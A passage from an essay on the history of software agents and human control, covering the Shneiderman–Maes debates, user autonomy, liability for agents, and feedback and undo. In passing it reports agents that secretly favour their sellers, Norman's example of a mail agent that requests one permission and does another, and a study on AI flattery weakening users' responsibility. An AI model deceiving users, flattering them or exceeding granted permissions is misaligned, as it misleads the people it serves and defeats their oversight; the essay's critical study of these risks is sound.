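The first three sessions show that people who delegate an essay are less involved in it, as one would expect, but don't show such a loss. If a manager can't quote a letter that an assistant wrote, that doesn't suggest the manager has forgotten how to write. Connectivity is also hard to interpret. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more of it can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload, and that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain".

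Only the fourth session tested whether an effect remained after the tool was taken away, and it is the weakest part of the study. It had 18 participants, and no group wrote on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so nobody can separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of writing about the same topic twice.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raised this problem and several others in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculated that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80 percent chance, the same calculation gives roughly 100, still almost twice the 54 who took part. With 54 participants, the chance of detecting such an effect was only about even.

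They also found the statistics hard to check. The team ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how it chose them or making clear how it corrected for running so many. In some frequency bands the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group, which doesn't fit a simple decline in connectivity as help increases. The paper also contradicts itself on the fourth session. Its results section reports that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the students who had just started using it, but its discussion reports the reverse.

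Stanković and colleagues thought the search group's results were evidence against cognitive debt, because those students relied on a tool and could still quote their essays. But the students may have been able to quote them because they used Google to find material and still had to write the sentences themselves. As in the experiments on levels of automation, which part of the task a person keeps may matter more than whether they have help.

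Testing people later, without the tool, would give better evidence about their skills. *PAUSE* (2026), which proposes software to help people reflect on their use of AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring programs over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve for them, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they had retained. Such tests measure skill much more directly than a brain recording does. But other things in students' lives also changed during those ten years, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule them out as causes.

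*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises a difficulty for Maes's reply, and a better chatbot wouldn't remove it. She assumed that people decide for themselves what to hand over and what to learn, but deciding this also takes judgement. The researchers suggest that students who routinely delegate their thinking may weaken the abilities they need to regulate their use of AI. They did find that neither academic seniority nor experience with the tools automatically made students use them responsibly.

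### Autonomy as a test of a good agent

Batya Friedman, a computer scientist at Colby College, and Helen Nissenbaum, of Princeton's University Center for Human Values, wrote about users' possible loss of autonomy, which is a more exact description than "dumb". *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1997) noted that researchers already judged agents by qualities such as competence, correctness, efficiency and reliability, and proposed adding user autonomy. An agent can do well on all the other qualities and still leave people less able to pursue their own aims.

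*User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), the call for a workshop on who should control what in a computer system, defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. This definition explains what is right in Maes's example. Most drivers want to get somewhere and don't want to repair engines, so a mechanic serves their goals, and they lose no autonomy by not knowing how cars work.

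At the workshop they described four ways in which a design can undermine autonomy. A designer who avoids them promotes it.

- The system may lack a capability that the user needs. A colleague of theirs, whom they call Jim, had video-conferencing equipment put into his office and discovered after the first call that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He attached an index card to the camera as a flap and sewed a felt bag to muffle the microphone.
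- The capability may exist but be too complex to use, for instance because it takes a long sequence of keystrokes or an intricate calculation. The Kasbah traders who disliked choosing between price curves had a mild form of this problem.
- The user may not be able to find out how the system works. A mail filter can do an excellent job and still hide why it deleted certain messages.
- The makers may misrepresent the system. If the text on the box promises more than the software can do, buyers will plan around abilities that it doesn't have.

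Hidden workings matter most for agents that learn. The workshop's organisers and participants gave credit to agents that justify a suggestion with a similar past case, as Maes and Kozierok's did. But they thought this wasn't enough, because a user still couldn't check whether the agent's judgements followed the user's own principles. Seeing a similar past message doesn't tell the user how much weight the agent gave to the sender and how much to the subject line, so the user can agree with a suggestion the agent made for a bad reason.

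Shneiderman found an example by accident in one of his debates with Maes. She had suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent, and a colleague was taking pictures with it as they spoke. Nearly all the pictures were useless. The camera worked as designed, focusing on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame, but the colleague didn't know this and had been focusing on the poster behind the speakers.

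People at the workshop described similar cases in ordinary software. Macintosh installation programs put new files wherever they were needed and sometimes moved or deleted old ones. This was convenient until something went wrong, when owners didn't know what had gone where and found it extremely difficult to undo the installation. A company that made software for professional animators placed few constraints on them, which gave them speed and flexibility but also more crashes. Some animators accepted the crashes in exchange for control, while others would have given up some control for a more reliable program.

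A case from the US Navy bears most directly on judgement. Mark Rosenstein's group built a program to teach students how to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them came to understand the structure of the problem well. The Navy wanted students to learn one fixed procedure, so it was unhappy with the prototype. It had good reasons. Many people rotate through these jobs and need a common procedure to communicate, and a fixed sequence is more likely to succeed under stress. But when equipment breaks, someone who has learned only the procedure may not know what else to try.

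The workshop accepted that designers must sometimes limit autonomy. For safety, they may have to restrict users who are malicious or have poor judgement. Users may also have to give up lesser wishes to reach an important goal. Standard interfaces leave less room for individual preferences, but they can increase users' control overall because people don't have to learn each new system from scratch.

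These limits are sensible, but they leave designers with little guidance when autonomy conflicts with something else, because the framework gives no way to measure how much autonomy a design adds or removes. The framework also has trouble with the harm that worried Lanier, in which a user's interests drift towards whatever an agent offers. That user still acts on their own desires, at least as they now are, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition allows people to discover new goals through using technology. Calling the drift a loss of autonomy requires a way to tell goals the user discovered from goals the agent induced, which the definition doesn't provide.

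### Whom the agent serves

Whether a user discovers a goal or has one induced matters most when somebody profits from the change. Lanier predicted that if people saw the world through agents, advertising would become the art of controlling agents, by bribing or hacking them. Advertising agencies would turn into "counter-agent agencies" that learned how agents worked in order to attract them. Ordinary people wouldn't have that information, so agents would pass over whatever those people had to offer. He thought the danger would grow once agents were choosing medicines and schools as well as music.

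A seller who supplies the agent can bias it without hacking it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid give examples in the chapter on agents in *The Social Life of Information* (2000). Amazon's recommendations had something of the charm of advice from a corner shop, until it emerged that publishers had paid for some of them. American Airlines ran a reservation system that was supposed to find every available flight but subtly favoured the airline's own. Amazon also had a program that promised to find the cheapest copy of an out-of-print book, but customers complained that it often recommended a more expensive one. Brown and Duguid asked whether such an agent is inept or corrupt, and whether its user can tell the difference.

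Watching how often an agent is right, as Maes advised, is usually a poor way to find out whom it serves. Suppose an agent recommends 50 books a year and its owner likes 70 percent of them, or 35. The seller then gives ten of the places to publishers who pay, and the owner likes only half of those books. The total falls to 33, and no reader would notice two fewer good books in a year.

Delegating a purchase can also deprive people of the chance to work out what they want. Brown and Duguid cite the anthropologist Jean Lave, who studied supermarket shoppers. The shoppers set out with lists and afterwards explained their choices in terms of best buys and lowest prices. In the shop, though, they kept changing their goals and preferences, and partly discovered or created those preferences as they went along. An agent that bought exactly what was on the original list would have saved them the trip,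 but they would not have done this thinking. That loss hardly matters for a routine purchase, such as the same washing powder every month. Lave's study supports Lanier's suspicion that a model of a person's wants leaves something out, and unlike his remarks about the Newton, it is based on observation.

Brown and Duguid warned that owners could end up accountable for agents they don't control. Maes wanted people to take responsibility for their agents, but she was thinking of software that runs on its owner's behalf. Buyers are much harder to hold responsible for a purchase when the seller built the agent and they can't see how it ranks the choices. Better explanations might help a few expert users, but for everyone else Brown and Duguid looked to institutions. Hardly anyone can inspect a cash machine, for example, but people use it because they trust the bank that runs it and the bank's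 regulators.

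## Keeping the user in direct control instead

Brown and Duguid hoped institutions would make agents trustworthy, but Shneiderman wanted people to need agents less. He thought a good enough interface would let people do most things quickly themselves and know what they had done. He defended this view against Maes twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Near the start, he said responsibility would be the central issue.

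Shneiderman planned to make better use of people's eyesight. A typical screen of the time showed about 40 icons in two or three windows. He wanted 4,000 or more items on the screen, arranged so that people could see all the possibilities and move among them.

### FilmFinder

His main example was FilmFinder, a program for choosing a film to watch. Ahlberg and Shneiderman designed it for browsing, in which people keep changing what they are looking for, rather than for composing precise queries (*Visual Information Seeking*).

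The screen shows 1,500 films as dots, arranged horizontally by year and vertically by popularity in video rentals, and coloured by type of film. The user narrows the collection by dragging a slider to remove films that are too long, or by pressing a button to leave only dramas or only action films. The user can also zoom in on recent, popular films. The display updates within 100 milliseconds, so dots vanish while the user is still dragging and come back if the user drags the other way. Once fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear. Selecting one opens a card with a description and cast details.

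If each filter keeps about a quarter of the films, three are enough to reduce 1,500 to 375, then 94, then 23.

The design also uses what *Visual Information Seeking* calls "tight coupling", in which the results of one search suggest the next. Someone who opens a card and notices Sean Connery can then search for his other films. This lets users rethink what they want as they go along, like the supermarket shoppers Lave observed.

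### What the dots revealed

Shneiderman's laboratory used a general-purpose version of the same software for Maryland's juvenile justice department. According to the University of Maryland's *User Interfaces for Juvenile Justice Information Systems*, the project ran from 1994 to 1996 and involved a system that 600 employees used.

In the debate, Shneiderman showed a display that plotted 4,700 young offenders as dots. The horizontal axis showed age, from 10 to 19, and the vertical axis showed the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but far more dots than the department had expected lay well above that limit.

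The display also contained some yellow lines, which the team took for a bug in the program. When they clicked on the dots in these lines, they found that the young people had all come in on the same day, in the same county, for possessing narcotics. The police had made mass drug arrests, and officials had put everyone on treatment plans at the same time. Their dots lined up because they had all waited the same number of days.

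A simple agent could have reported the late cases, because the rules specify the number 25. It could have reported the lines only if its programmer had already thought to look for cases that arrive in batches. Shneiderman argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate every pattern people can spot in a tenth of a second.

This example supports Shneiderman's argument less firmly than he suggested. Once someone has the idea, it is easy to write a program that looks for cases with the same date, place and charge. A general program for finding clusters might even report these arrests without anyone specifying the pattern, though it would probably report many meaningless clusters too. Shneiderman also chose an example in which people noticed the pattern, and he gave no figures on how often people looking at such displays miss one.

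Even so, the example shows how responsibility is linked to what an official can see. An official who sees all 4,700 cases can notice something that nobody specified, open individual records to check it, and give reasons for what happens next. If an agent supplies a list of late cases instead, the official can explain the decision to trust the list but may be unable to explain what it left out.

The cockpit studies do little to undermine this argument, although many people in them ignored accurate gauges, because those people were monitoring a program while doing other work. A FilmFinder user causes each change on the screen and is looking at the screen when it happens. The argument is weaker for an official who glances at the display once a month.

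The laboratory built LifeLines for decisions about a single person. It draws a young offender's court cases, placements and reviews as lines on one screen. One placement has a thicker line because a court found the youth guilty of stealing a car. Critical information, such as a risk of suicide, always appears on the screen, and clicking on a line shows its details. If an agent summarized the file instead, it would have to choose what to leave out.

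### Repetitive work without an agent

FilmFinder helps people make choices but wouldn't save anyone from filing sixty messages a day. For work like that, Shneiderman proposed that users program the computer by direct manipulation. His paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* gives the example of a car radio. The driver tunes to a station, holds down a button to store it, and later presses the button to return to it. Similarly, some word processors of the time could record a series of commands as a "macro" and replay it.

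To handle mail this way, the user would file one message, show the computer which features matter, and tell it to do the same with similar messages. The computer would do the repetitive work, as Maes's agent would, but the user would decide what the pattern is. Shneiderman also wanted users to be able to stop such a program partway and undo unexpected damage.

Shneiderman compared this with Eager, a program by Allen Cypher that watched people work in Apple's HyperCard. When Eager recognised two similar sequences of actions, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to carry out the rest. Cypher tested it on seven people with encouraging results, but Shneiderman noted that the approach had proved hard to extend beyond a couple of specific tasks. He also thought that users quickly come to distrust a program that sometimes guesses wrong.

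The evidence on that last point is mixed. False alarms lead people to ignore automation, but in the complacency experiments people kept relying on a program that missed nearly half the faults. If an agent makes occasional mistakes, people may trust it too much or too little, depending partly on how visible the mistakes are.

Maes's objection to hand-written rules applies to recorded macros too, because the user still has to create and update them. Shneiderman admitted in the debate that the tools he had in mind hardly existed. He said it was embarrassing that graphical interfaces had been widely available for 15 years and still had no graphical macros.

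### Maes's replies

Maes denied offering agents as a replacement for good interfaces. Her agents worked alongside an ordinary interface, and users needed to be able to bypass them. But she thought sliders and displays had limits.

Her first reason was the web. She said nobody could visualise it because so many people had built it without a common structure and kept changing it. Shneiderman's filters could handle the web's size. If each filter keeps a quarter of the items, eight are enough to cut a million pages to fewer than 25. But web pages share few attributes like a film's year, length and rental record, so a designer has little to put on the axes or attach to the sliders. Size is a problem for the overview, because a screen with a million pixels can give 5,000 items 200 pixels each, but a million items only one each.

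Maes also argued that Shneiderman designed for professionals, whereas her users had little training and might spend only a couple of hours a week on the web. In a statement for the second debate, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she predicted that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few could afford. Shneiderman disputed the assumption about training because he thought novices could quickly learn the basics of a direct manipulation interface, usually by watching someone more experienced.

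Her best reply was that she wouldn't want to fix her car's engine however good the interface was. Choosing a film could be another such task, because people sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and have an agent suggest something. FilmFinder is useful to people who enjoy looking or care about the choice, but for others choosing is still work, even if the tool makes it faster.

Finally, she argued that delegating a task does not mean giving up all control, since someone who takes a car to a mechanic gives up control only over the details. This is a good answer as long as the user can see when the result is bad. To notice that a list of young offenders was incomplete, the user would need the overview that Shneiderman wanted to provide.

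### Where they disagreed

Maes thought that they disagreed partly because they were working on different problems, and a comparison of their examples supports her.

| | Shneiderman | Maes |
|---|---|---|
| User | A professional working with records | A consumer with little training |
| Material | Well-organised data with known attributes | Web pages that many people keep changing |
| Harm from an error | Possibly serious, as in a young offender's case | Usually a few wasted seconds |
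| What the user is responsible for | Each step, because the user takes it | The agent, because it runs on the user's behalf |

The first three rows are differences of subject, so someone could accept both positions by using a display for court records and an agent for films. The fourth is a real disagreement. In her written statement, Maes contrasted delegation with "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes", yet in the debate she said that people should take responsibility for their agents. The two statements are consistent if users are responsible for an agent as an employer is for an assistant's work, without approving each action. Shneiderman doubted that people would accept responsibility for actions they hadn't taken and couldn't predict.

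Shneiderman and Maes also made different guesses about what people want. Shneiderman believed that most users want to master a system and feel that they did the job themselves, while Maes believed that users often just want the job done. Neither had measured this. Shneiderman ended by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks, but his own evidence was incomplete. His laboratory had shown that people found information faster with displays like FilmFinder than with queries in ordinary language, but this comparison did not include an agent.

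### Predictable above, adaptive below

Shneiderman and Maes moved closer to agreement during the debates. Shneiderman praised Firefly, the recommendation service from Maes's group, and joked that he couldn't find any agents on its website, only a lovely direct manipulation interface. Maes replied that an agent was still following users' preferences and making recommendations, though nobody had drawn it as a character.

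In the speech where he praised Firefly, Shneiderman also conceded "half a point" and described software as having two levels. Users want a predictable, controllable interface, but adaptive algorithms can be useful underneath. When someone saves a file, for example, the computer determines how to compress it and where on the disk to put the pieces. The user sees only that the file is saved and can be opened again. A car engine likewise adjusts to the temperature and fuel mixture, while the driver turns the key and presses the pedal.

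Both examples work because the adaptation doesn't change what the user gets. However the computer arranges the disk, it returns the same file. In a recommendation program, the adaptation isn't confined to the lower level, because when the program changes its estimate of someone's taste, the list of films they see changes too.

Maes suggested a better combination, in which an agent could learn a person's interests and highlight the parts of FilmFinder's display where they were likely to find something they would enjoy. The highlighting might change every week, but the other films would stay visible and in the same places. The user could follow or ignore the agent's advice, as with a list of ten recommendations, but could also see what the agent had passed over. Two years later, Horvitz's LookOut also combined automation with direct manipulation, by opening the ordinary calendar for the user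 to correct.

Near the end, an audience member asked Shneiderman how much autonomous behaviour direct manipulation allowed. He said he favoured more automation as long as users kept their sense of control and their responsibility, and he repeated the word "responsibility" twice. By this point he objected less to automation than to words such as "agent", "smart" and "intelligent", which he thought led designers to neglect the interface and encouraged everyone else to blame the computer.

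### Blaming the computer

Shneiderman said he could show many newspaper articles that held a computer responsible. He wanted it to be clear that programmers or operators cause computer failures. In his conference paper he complained that agent designs rarely let users monitor the agent's performance. He was also disturbed that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervising agents as a topic.

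He used the out-of-focus photographs from the March debate to show how responsibility might be divided among the people involved, with none going to the camera. He took part of it himself for not giving adequate instructions to Alan Wexelblat, who took the pictures. Wexelblat might share it as the person using the camera, and so might the manufacturer, because the design gave too little feedback. Most cases of delegation involve the same three parties: someone who sets the task up, someone who uses the device and someone who designed it. The story also weakens Shneiderman's concern with words a little, because Wexelblat misunderstood the camera even though its makers sold it as a camera, not an agent.

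Batya Friedman, who later worked with Nissenbaum on user autonomy, had already studied whether people hold computers responsible. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students for an hour and a half each, using two cases. In one, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, an error led a computer to reject a qualified job applicant. Each case had three versions: the computer worked alone, a person with little authority or expertise operated it, or an expert with authority supervised it. In the radiation case, the operator was a hospital orderly and the supervisor was the attending physician.

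Most of the students (79 percent) said that computers make decisions, and 45 percent said that computers have intentions. Everyone who said that computers make decisions added that computers decide differently from people. On average, 21 percent blamed the computer for the error, with no significant difference between the two cases or among the three versions. That is about six students, so the share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 38 percent. Six people are also too few to show that an expert's supervision makes no difference.

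The students' reasons are more revealing than the totals. The percentages below are shares of the reasons they gave, not of the students.

| | The computer | The people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for blaming | It took part in the events that led to harm (96%) | They fell short of a reasonable standard, for instance through negligence (80%) |
| Reasons for not blaming | It lacks the qualities that would make it a thing one can blame (97%) | They met the standard (55%) or deferred to an authority (41%) |

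The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal responsibility, which means only that something helped bring about a result, from kinds of responsibility that involve duties or fault. Nearly all the reasons for blaming the computer were causal. Some students may have blamed it the way a driver blames faulty brakes, which the driver can do while also holding the garage responsible.

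The study therefore gives Shneiderman partial support. It shows that even people who know how computers work sometimes blame them. Friedman and Millett also drew a conclusion close to his, that designers should make clear which person is responsible for the consequences. But they didn't test his claim about language, which would have required describing the same program as an agent to some students and as a tool to others. They also didn't show that students who put more blame on the computer put less on the people.

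### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, examined how American law would treat harm done by an agent. They reported that courts had not accepted defences like "but my agent did it", which a user might offer if their agent damaged someone else's system. This was consistent with Shneiderman's view that the responsible party must be a person.

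However, the person held legally liable would not always be the one Shneiderman had in mind. When an ordinary program causes damage, it is often because of something the user did. An agent's user doesn't direct each action and can't be expected to know about all of them. Heckman and Wobbrock therefore thought an agent's autonomy might make its designer liable more often than its user.

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the designer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the designer is legally responsible for harm of that kind, and the designer must have no recognised defence. One test of reasonable care compares the probability and size of an injury with the burden of preventing it. Suppose 10,000 people use an agent that tidies up old files, and each year it destroys something worth $500 for one user in a thousand. Ten users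 would then be expected to lose $500 each, a total of $5,000 a year. Failing to prevent this looks careless if prevention would have cost $2,000 a year, but may not if it would have cost $50,000.

A court can also divide the blame, much as Shneiderman did with the photographs. Heckman and Wobbrock imagined a user who ignores a printed warning and loses the contents of a disk, with the user 90 percent at fault and the designer 10 percent. If the contents were worth $1,000, the user would recover $100 in some states and nothing in states that deny damages to anyone who is mostly at fault.

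Agents that learn are harder to fit into these rules, because a designer is usually liable only for harm that she could reasonably have foreseen. A designer can't foresee everything an agent will learn from thousands of different users, and Heckman and Wobbrock thought this might excuse her. But users have little control over how the agent learns, so someone harmed by a learned habit might find it hard to make either the designer or the user pay.

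Strict product liability requires no proof of carelessness, but in most states it didn't cover purely financial losses. Heckman and Wobbrock invented Stockbroker Stanley, an animated financier in a fine suit whose terrible advice loses thousands of people their savings. His clients could not have used strict liability in most states, but they might have had a better case for misrepresentation, because people tend to think a lifelike character is more competent than it is. Shneiderman feared that human-like agents would weaken people's responsibility, but Stanley's suit and confident manner could increase his designer's liability.

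Steven Frank expected a more radical change in the law, with the standards for judging people and machines beginning to merge as their tasks became more alike (cited in Wobbrock, 1998, *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents*). Heckman and Wobbrock disagreed, and said they did not expect to see agents on trial.

The history of aviation suggests that people may get the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent, a danger Shneiderman did not emphasise. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* looked at how law and society responded to autopilots and cruise control, and found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of people's tasks. Holding users responsible is fair only if they have real control, so Shneiderman's two demands need to go together.

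A more recent approach transfers responsibility along with control. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The brief suggests this is a useful parallel for AI agents, though it is harder to identify the responsible party when several companies develop, adapt and deploy one agent.

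### High automation with high control

By 2019 Shneiderman was working on recommendation programs himself. A paper in the technical reports of HCIL, his laboratory at Maryland, describes a program that recommends sequences of steps, such as medical treatments or courses of study, and gives users more insight into the recommendations and more control over them. This resembles the combination he and Maes had discussed in 1997, but applies it to decisions with much higher stakes than choosing a film.

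In 2020 Shneiderman generalised the idea by treating automation and human control as separate dimensions. Scales of autonomy, including Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, usually put them on a single line, so that more automation means less human control. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) explains that, in his view, the most reliable, safe and trustworthy systems have a high level of both. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) uses the same framework to argue that designers can make AI more autonomous and still keep it under human control.

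*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) uses a modern digital camera to illustrate high automation combined with high user control. The camera measures the light and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer has immediate control over the picture. An automatic writing program that took no direction from its user would have high automation but low user control.

The camera shows that automation and user control can go together, but not that they always do. The photographer chooses the subject and the moment, and the camera handles settings that most people don't care about. If the camera also chose the subject, the photographer would have less control over what mattered. Similarly, when Maes's mail agent files messages, a user who only wants them in the right folders loses nothing important, but a user who wants to decide what is worth reading loses some of that control. Automation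 and control are compatible when the program takes over the details and the user keeps the decisions they care about, which is close to what Maes said about mechanics.

Shneiderman still rejects the word "agent". In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), he argues that only people have goals and intentions and that AI is a tool, or a "supertool". He objects to the blank box in which people type requests to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because it doesn't show them what they could ask for. ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, for example, but he says most users don't know about them. He would keep the box and add a panel on which users could tick a goal, style, tone and format. The AI could suggest settings, which the user could change. He had already proposed control panels in 1997 as an alternative to agents that build a model of their user.

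Such a panel would probably help people who don't know what to ask for, since it is easier to recognise an option than to think of it. But Shneiderman gives no results from users, although he had urged agent researchers to provide them. A panel for setting up a request also doesn't solve the problem of how to supervise a program that then works on its own for an hour. Ryen White, who has written that agents will transform search, raised this problem after hearing Shneiderman's talk. He found control especially interesting now that AI systems can take on long, complex tasks.

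Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, agreed with Shneiderman that AI has no agency but thought calling it "just a tool" understated its effects. Unlike a hammer, he replied, an AI system can change what people believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn and make it less clear who is accountable. He attributed these effects to companies deploying such systems as if they had agency. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Maes and her colleagues had tried to measure one such effect on students who wrote essays with a chatbot.

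In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), Shneiderman drew attention to a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that people flattered by an AI system became less willing to accept responsibility for their actions, less willing to apologise, and more convinced that they were in the right. This supports his suspicion that the way a computer addresses people can weaken their sense of responsibility. But the cause was unwarranted approval, which a program can give whatever it is called, so his claim about the word "agent" remains untested.

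## Showing users what an agent did and letting them reverse it

Shneiderman wanted people to keep doing most tasks themselves, with better tools. Other researchers expected people to delegate anyway and asked what users need after an agent has acted. Donald Norman, who had blamed cockpit failures on poor feedback, addressed this question in *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997, first published in 1994). He predicted that the main difficulties with agents would be social rather than technical.

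Norman wrote that household appliances already intimidated some people, and he wondered how they would feel when programs chose what they read and ranked and answered their mail. He expected confidence to come slowly, just as drivers took decades to accept the automatic choke and the automatic transmission. He also thought people had good reason to be wary, because large computer systems had a poor record.

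His remedy was a good conceptual model, meaning the user's picture of what a system does and why. A user with such a model would feel sure of four things:

- They can find out what the agent has done for them.
- Private matters stay private.
- The agent will not do anything expensive or unwanted without explicit permission.
- They can trace the agent's actual sequence of actions and undo any that seem unjustified.

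Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this. He suggested that agents at first keep their users up to date with graphics, sounds and short messages. Once people trusted an agent, complete reports would annoy them, so they should be able to cut the reports to a minimum but still see the full ones when they wanted. He compared the full reports to a bank statement, which many people like to be able to review every month although they seldom find an error.

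### Feeling in control and being in control

Norman wanted designers to build a technical structure that guarantees everything is under control, and to reassure users that it is. Designers can provide the reassurance without the guarantee. For example, the notice "60 messages filed" is just as reassuring when the agent has put 10 of them in the wrong folders.

Letting users adjust how much an agent reports adds to this risk. Users would cut the reports as they became comfortable with the agent, but the complacency experiments suggest that comfort is a poor measure of reliability. Some users will therefore reduce the reports from an agent that still needs watching.

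The full report gives users only limited help in finding mistakes. Suppose a mail agent files 60 messages a day and misfiles one every two days. A month's report has 1,800 entries, 15 of which are mistakes. A user who reads 20 entries at random has about a 15 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.

A bank statement is easier to check than an agent's report on the mail it has handled, because customers remember roughly what they bought and can spot a payment they never made. People who let an agent handle their mail don't know what arrived, so they have nothing to compare with the report. A bank may also refund a wrong payment weeks later, but a user who finds a misfiled invitation after the party can no longer attend.

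A designer could leave routine actions out of the reports and keep any that are unusual or hard to reverse. This would save users most of the reading, but it only works if the agent classifies its own actions correctly. An agent that mistakes an account-closure warning for a weekly digest and files it away will also treat the filing as routine and leave it out of the report.

The record also has to be accurate. Norman had seen a demonstration of a mail system in which an incoming message carried a small agent that requested permission to search the recipient's address book and send information back. The demonstration was harmless, but he pointed out that such an agent could request one thing and do another. The user would have given permission and would feel in control. To find out what the agent did, the user would need a record that doesn't rely on the agent's own description of its actions.

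### Undoing a change the user did not start

Erickson distinguished what an agent does from how it looks on the screen. He also identified three problems for people who use adaptive programs. They need to understand what the program did and why, control it when they want something else, and predict what it will do next.

Understanding an adaptive program's behavior is hard partly because different faults can look the same to the user. The program may fail to notice an event, misinterpret it, or respond by a rule that doesn't match what the user wants. If a mail agent doesn't flag an urgent message from the user's boss, it may have overlooked the message, mistaken it for a newsletter, or applied a rule that the boss's messages can wait. The user would have to fix each of these faults differently.

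People also make up explanations when they have none. Erickson imagined a program that teaches physics to a teenager and switches from equations to diagrams because the student learns better from diagrams. The student notices the change and wonders whether the program thinks he is stupid, and whether the equations will come back if he does better.

High school students did something similar when they tested a CD-ROM encyclopedia. Its designers had added "guides", stock characters such as a preacher and an inventor, each with its own list of suggested articles. One student became angry with the preacher because she couldn't see why it had led her to an article on Illinois history. When a bug made a guide disappear, another student concluded that it was angry and asked whether accepting its next suggestion would bring it back. Because this explanation was wrong, the student's idea for controlling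 the program could not work.

For control, the obvious remedy is an undo command. In an ordinary program, someone deletes a paragraph, sees that it was the wrong one and presses "undo". Erickson explained why this is harder when the user did not start the action:

- The user may notice the change late, when any clues to what happened have gone.
- The cause is hidden. A student who wants the equations back never gave a command to remove them, so he doesn't know what to reverse or where to look.
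- The user and the program may describe the same event differently. Someone looking for a way to control the lights on the fourth floor may find only an entry about shutting off a power subsystem.

Users also have to know that they can control the program, which is not obvious when lights go out by themselves. In Erickson's story about the Apple building, somebody turned the lights back on by hand, and the girl told her father to make the computer turn them off again. He had no way to do that, but he answered, with some irony, that the computer would turn them off in a few minutes.

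The switch on the wall reversed the program's action but left its rule in place, so the lights would soon go out again. To change the rule, anyone working late would have had to discover that an energy management system existed, find the person who ran it, and find out the system's name for the fourth floor.

An agent that learns has an advantage here, because a correction may change its later behaviour as well as undo its last action. Take the weekly digest that Maes and Kozierok's mail agent would have filed with a confidence of 0.90. Suppose the user moves a very similar message out of the folder, and the agent stores this as a new case at distance 1. If that case replaces the only earlier contrary one among the nearest five, confidence in filing the next digest falls to 1 − (2/4) ÷ (1/1), or 0.50. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the agent would go back to offering to file the digest instead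 of filing it. The user would have reversed the action and weakened the habit in one step, without having to find a rule to change, but only after noticing the misfiled message.

Sometimes other people have already responded to an action by the time the user wants to undo it. If a calendar agent wrongly accepts a meeting on Monday, its user can delete the entry on Wednesday, but by then five colleagues may have rearranged their week.

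Undo is much easier to provide for an agent that only displays things. In *How do we interact with an agent*, McCrickard and Cheng reported on students at Georgia Tech who designed agents in 1998 to show online news. The students made every function easily reversible except leaving the program. They argued that users who see no threat will experiment and discover what the program can do. This is a sensible way to help people build a conceptual model, but it suits a news display better than an agent that answers mail, because users can't safely experiment with replies to a client.

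### How DowQuest's users misread it

Erickson illustrated the problem of prediction with DowQuest, a commercial service from Dow Jones that searched the full text of more than 350 news sources. A user could type a request in plain English, such as "Tell me about the eruption of the Alaskan volcano". DowQuest dropped "tell", "me", "about", "the" and "of", searched for the remaining, less common words, and used a statistical formula to pick the 16 most "relevant" articles. It did not try to interpret the request. The first headline it returned was about proposed legislation, and the next three were about the volcano.

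The user could then choose the good articles and ask for more like them. DowQuest took the full text of those articles, removed the common words again, and searched with the most informative words that remained. This second step was the most powerful part of the system because a whole article offers many useful words, whereas the volcano request contains only three.

New users expected a lot, because a program that accepts plain English seems to understand it. When the first list contained obviously irrelevant articles, some decided the system was no good and never used it again, so they missed the step that worked best. Erickson thought this was reasonable for busy people, just as they would be right to reject a spreadsheet that added incorrectly.

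Only a few users gave up that early, but some of those who continued made a different mistake. They found the article they had just supplied as an example at the top of the new list. This is statistically inevitable, since every article resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other. But the users reasoned that an intelligent system wouldn't show them an article they had already seen if it had anything new, so they concluded that nothing else was relevant and ignored the rest of the list. The other 15 articles could all have been relevant for someone who had supplied a single example.

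Erickson gave no figures for how many users made these mistakes, so the case shows that the misunderstandings happened but not how common they were. A number of his findings came from an unpublished 1990 student project that Norman supervised. The case also shows that users can reason well and still make mistakes if they start from a wrong model. A small change to the display, such as labelling the first article "your example", might have prevented the second mistake without teaching users any statistics.

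### Glass boxes

According to Erickson, Thomas Malone and his colleagues at MIT had the motto "glass boxes, not black boxes", meaning that users should be able to see an agent's rules and change them.

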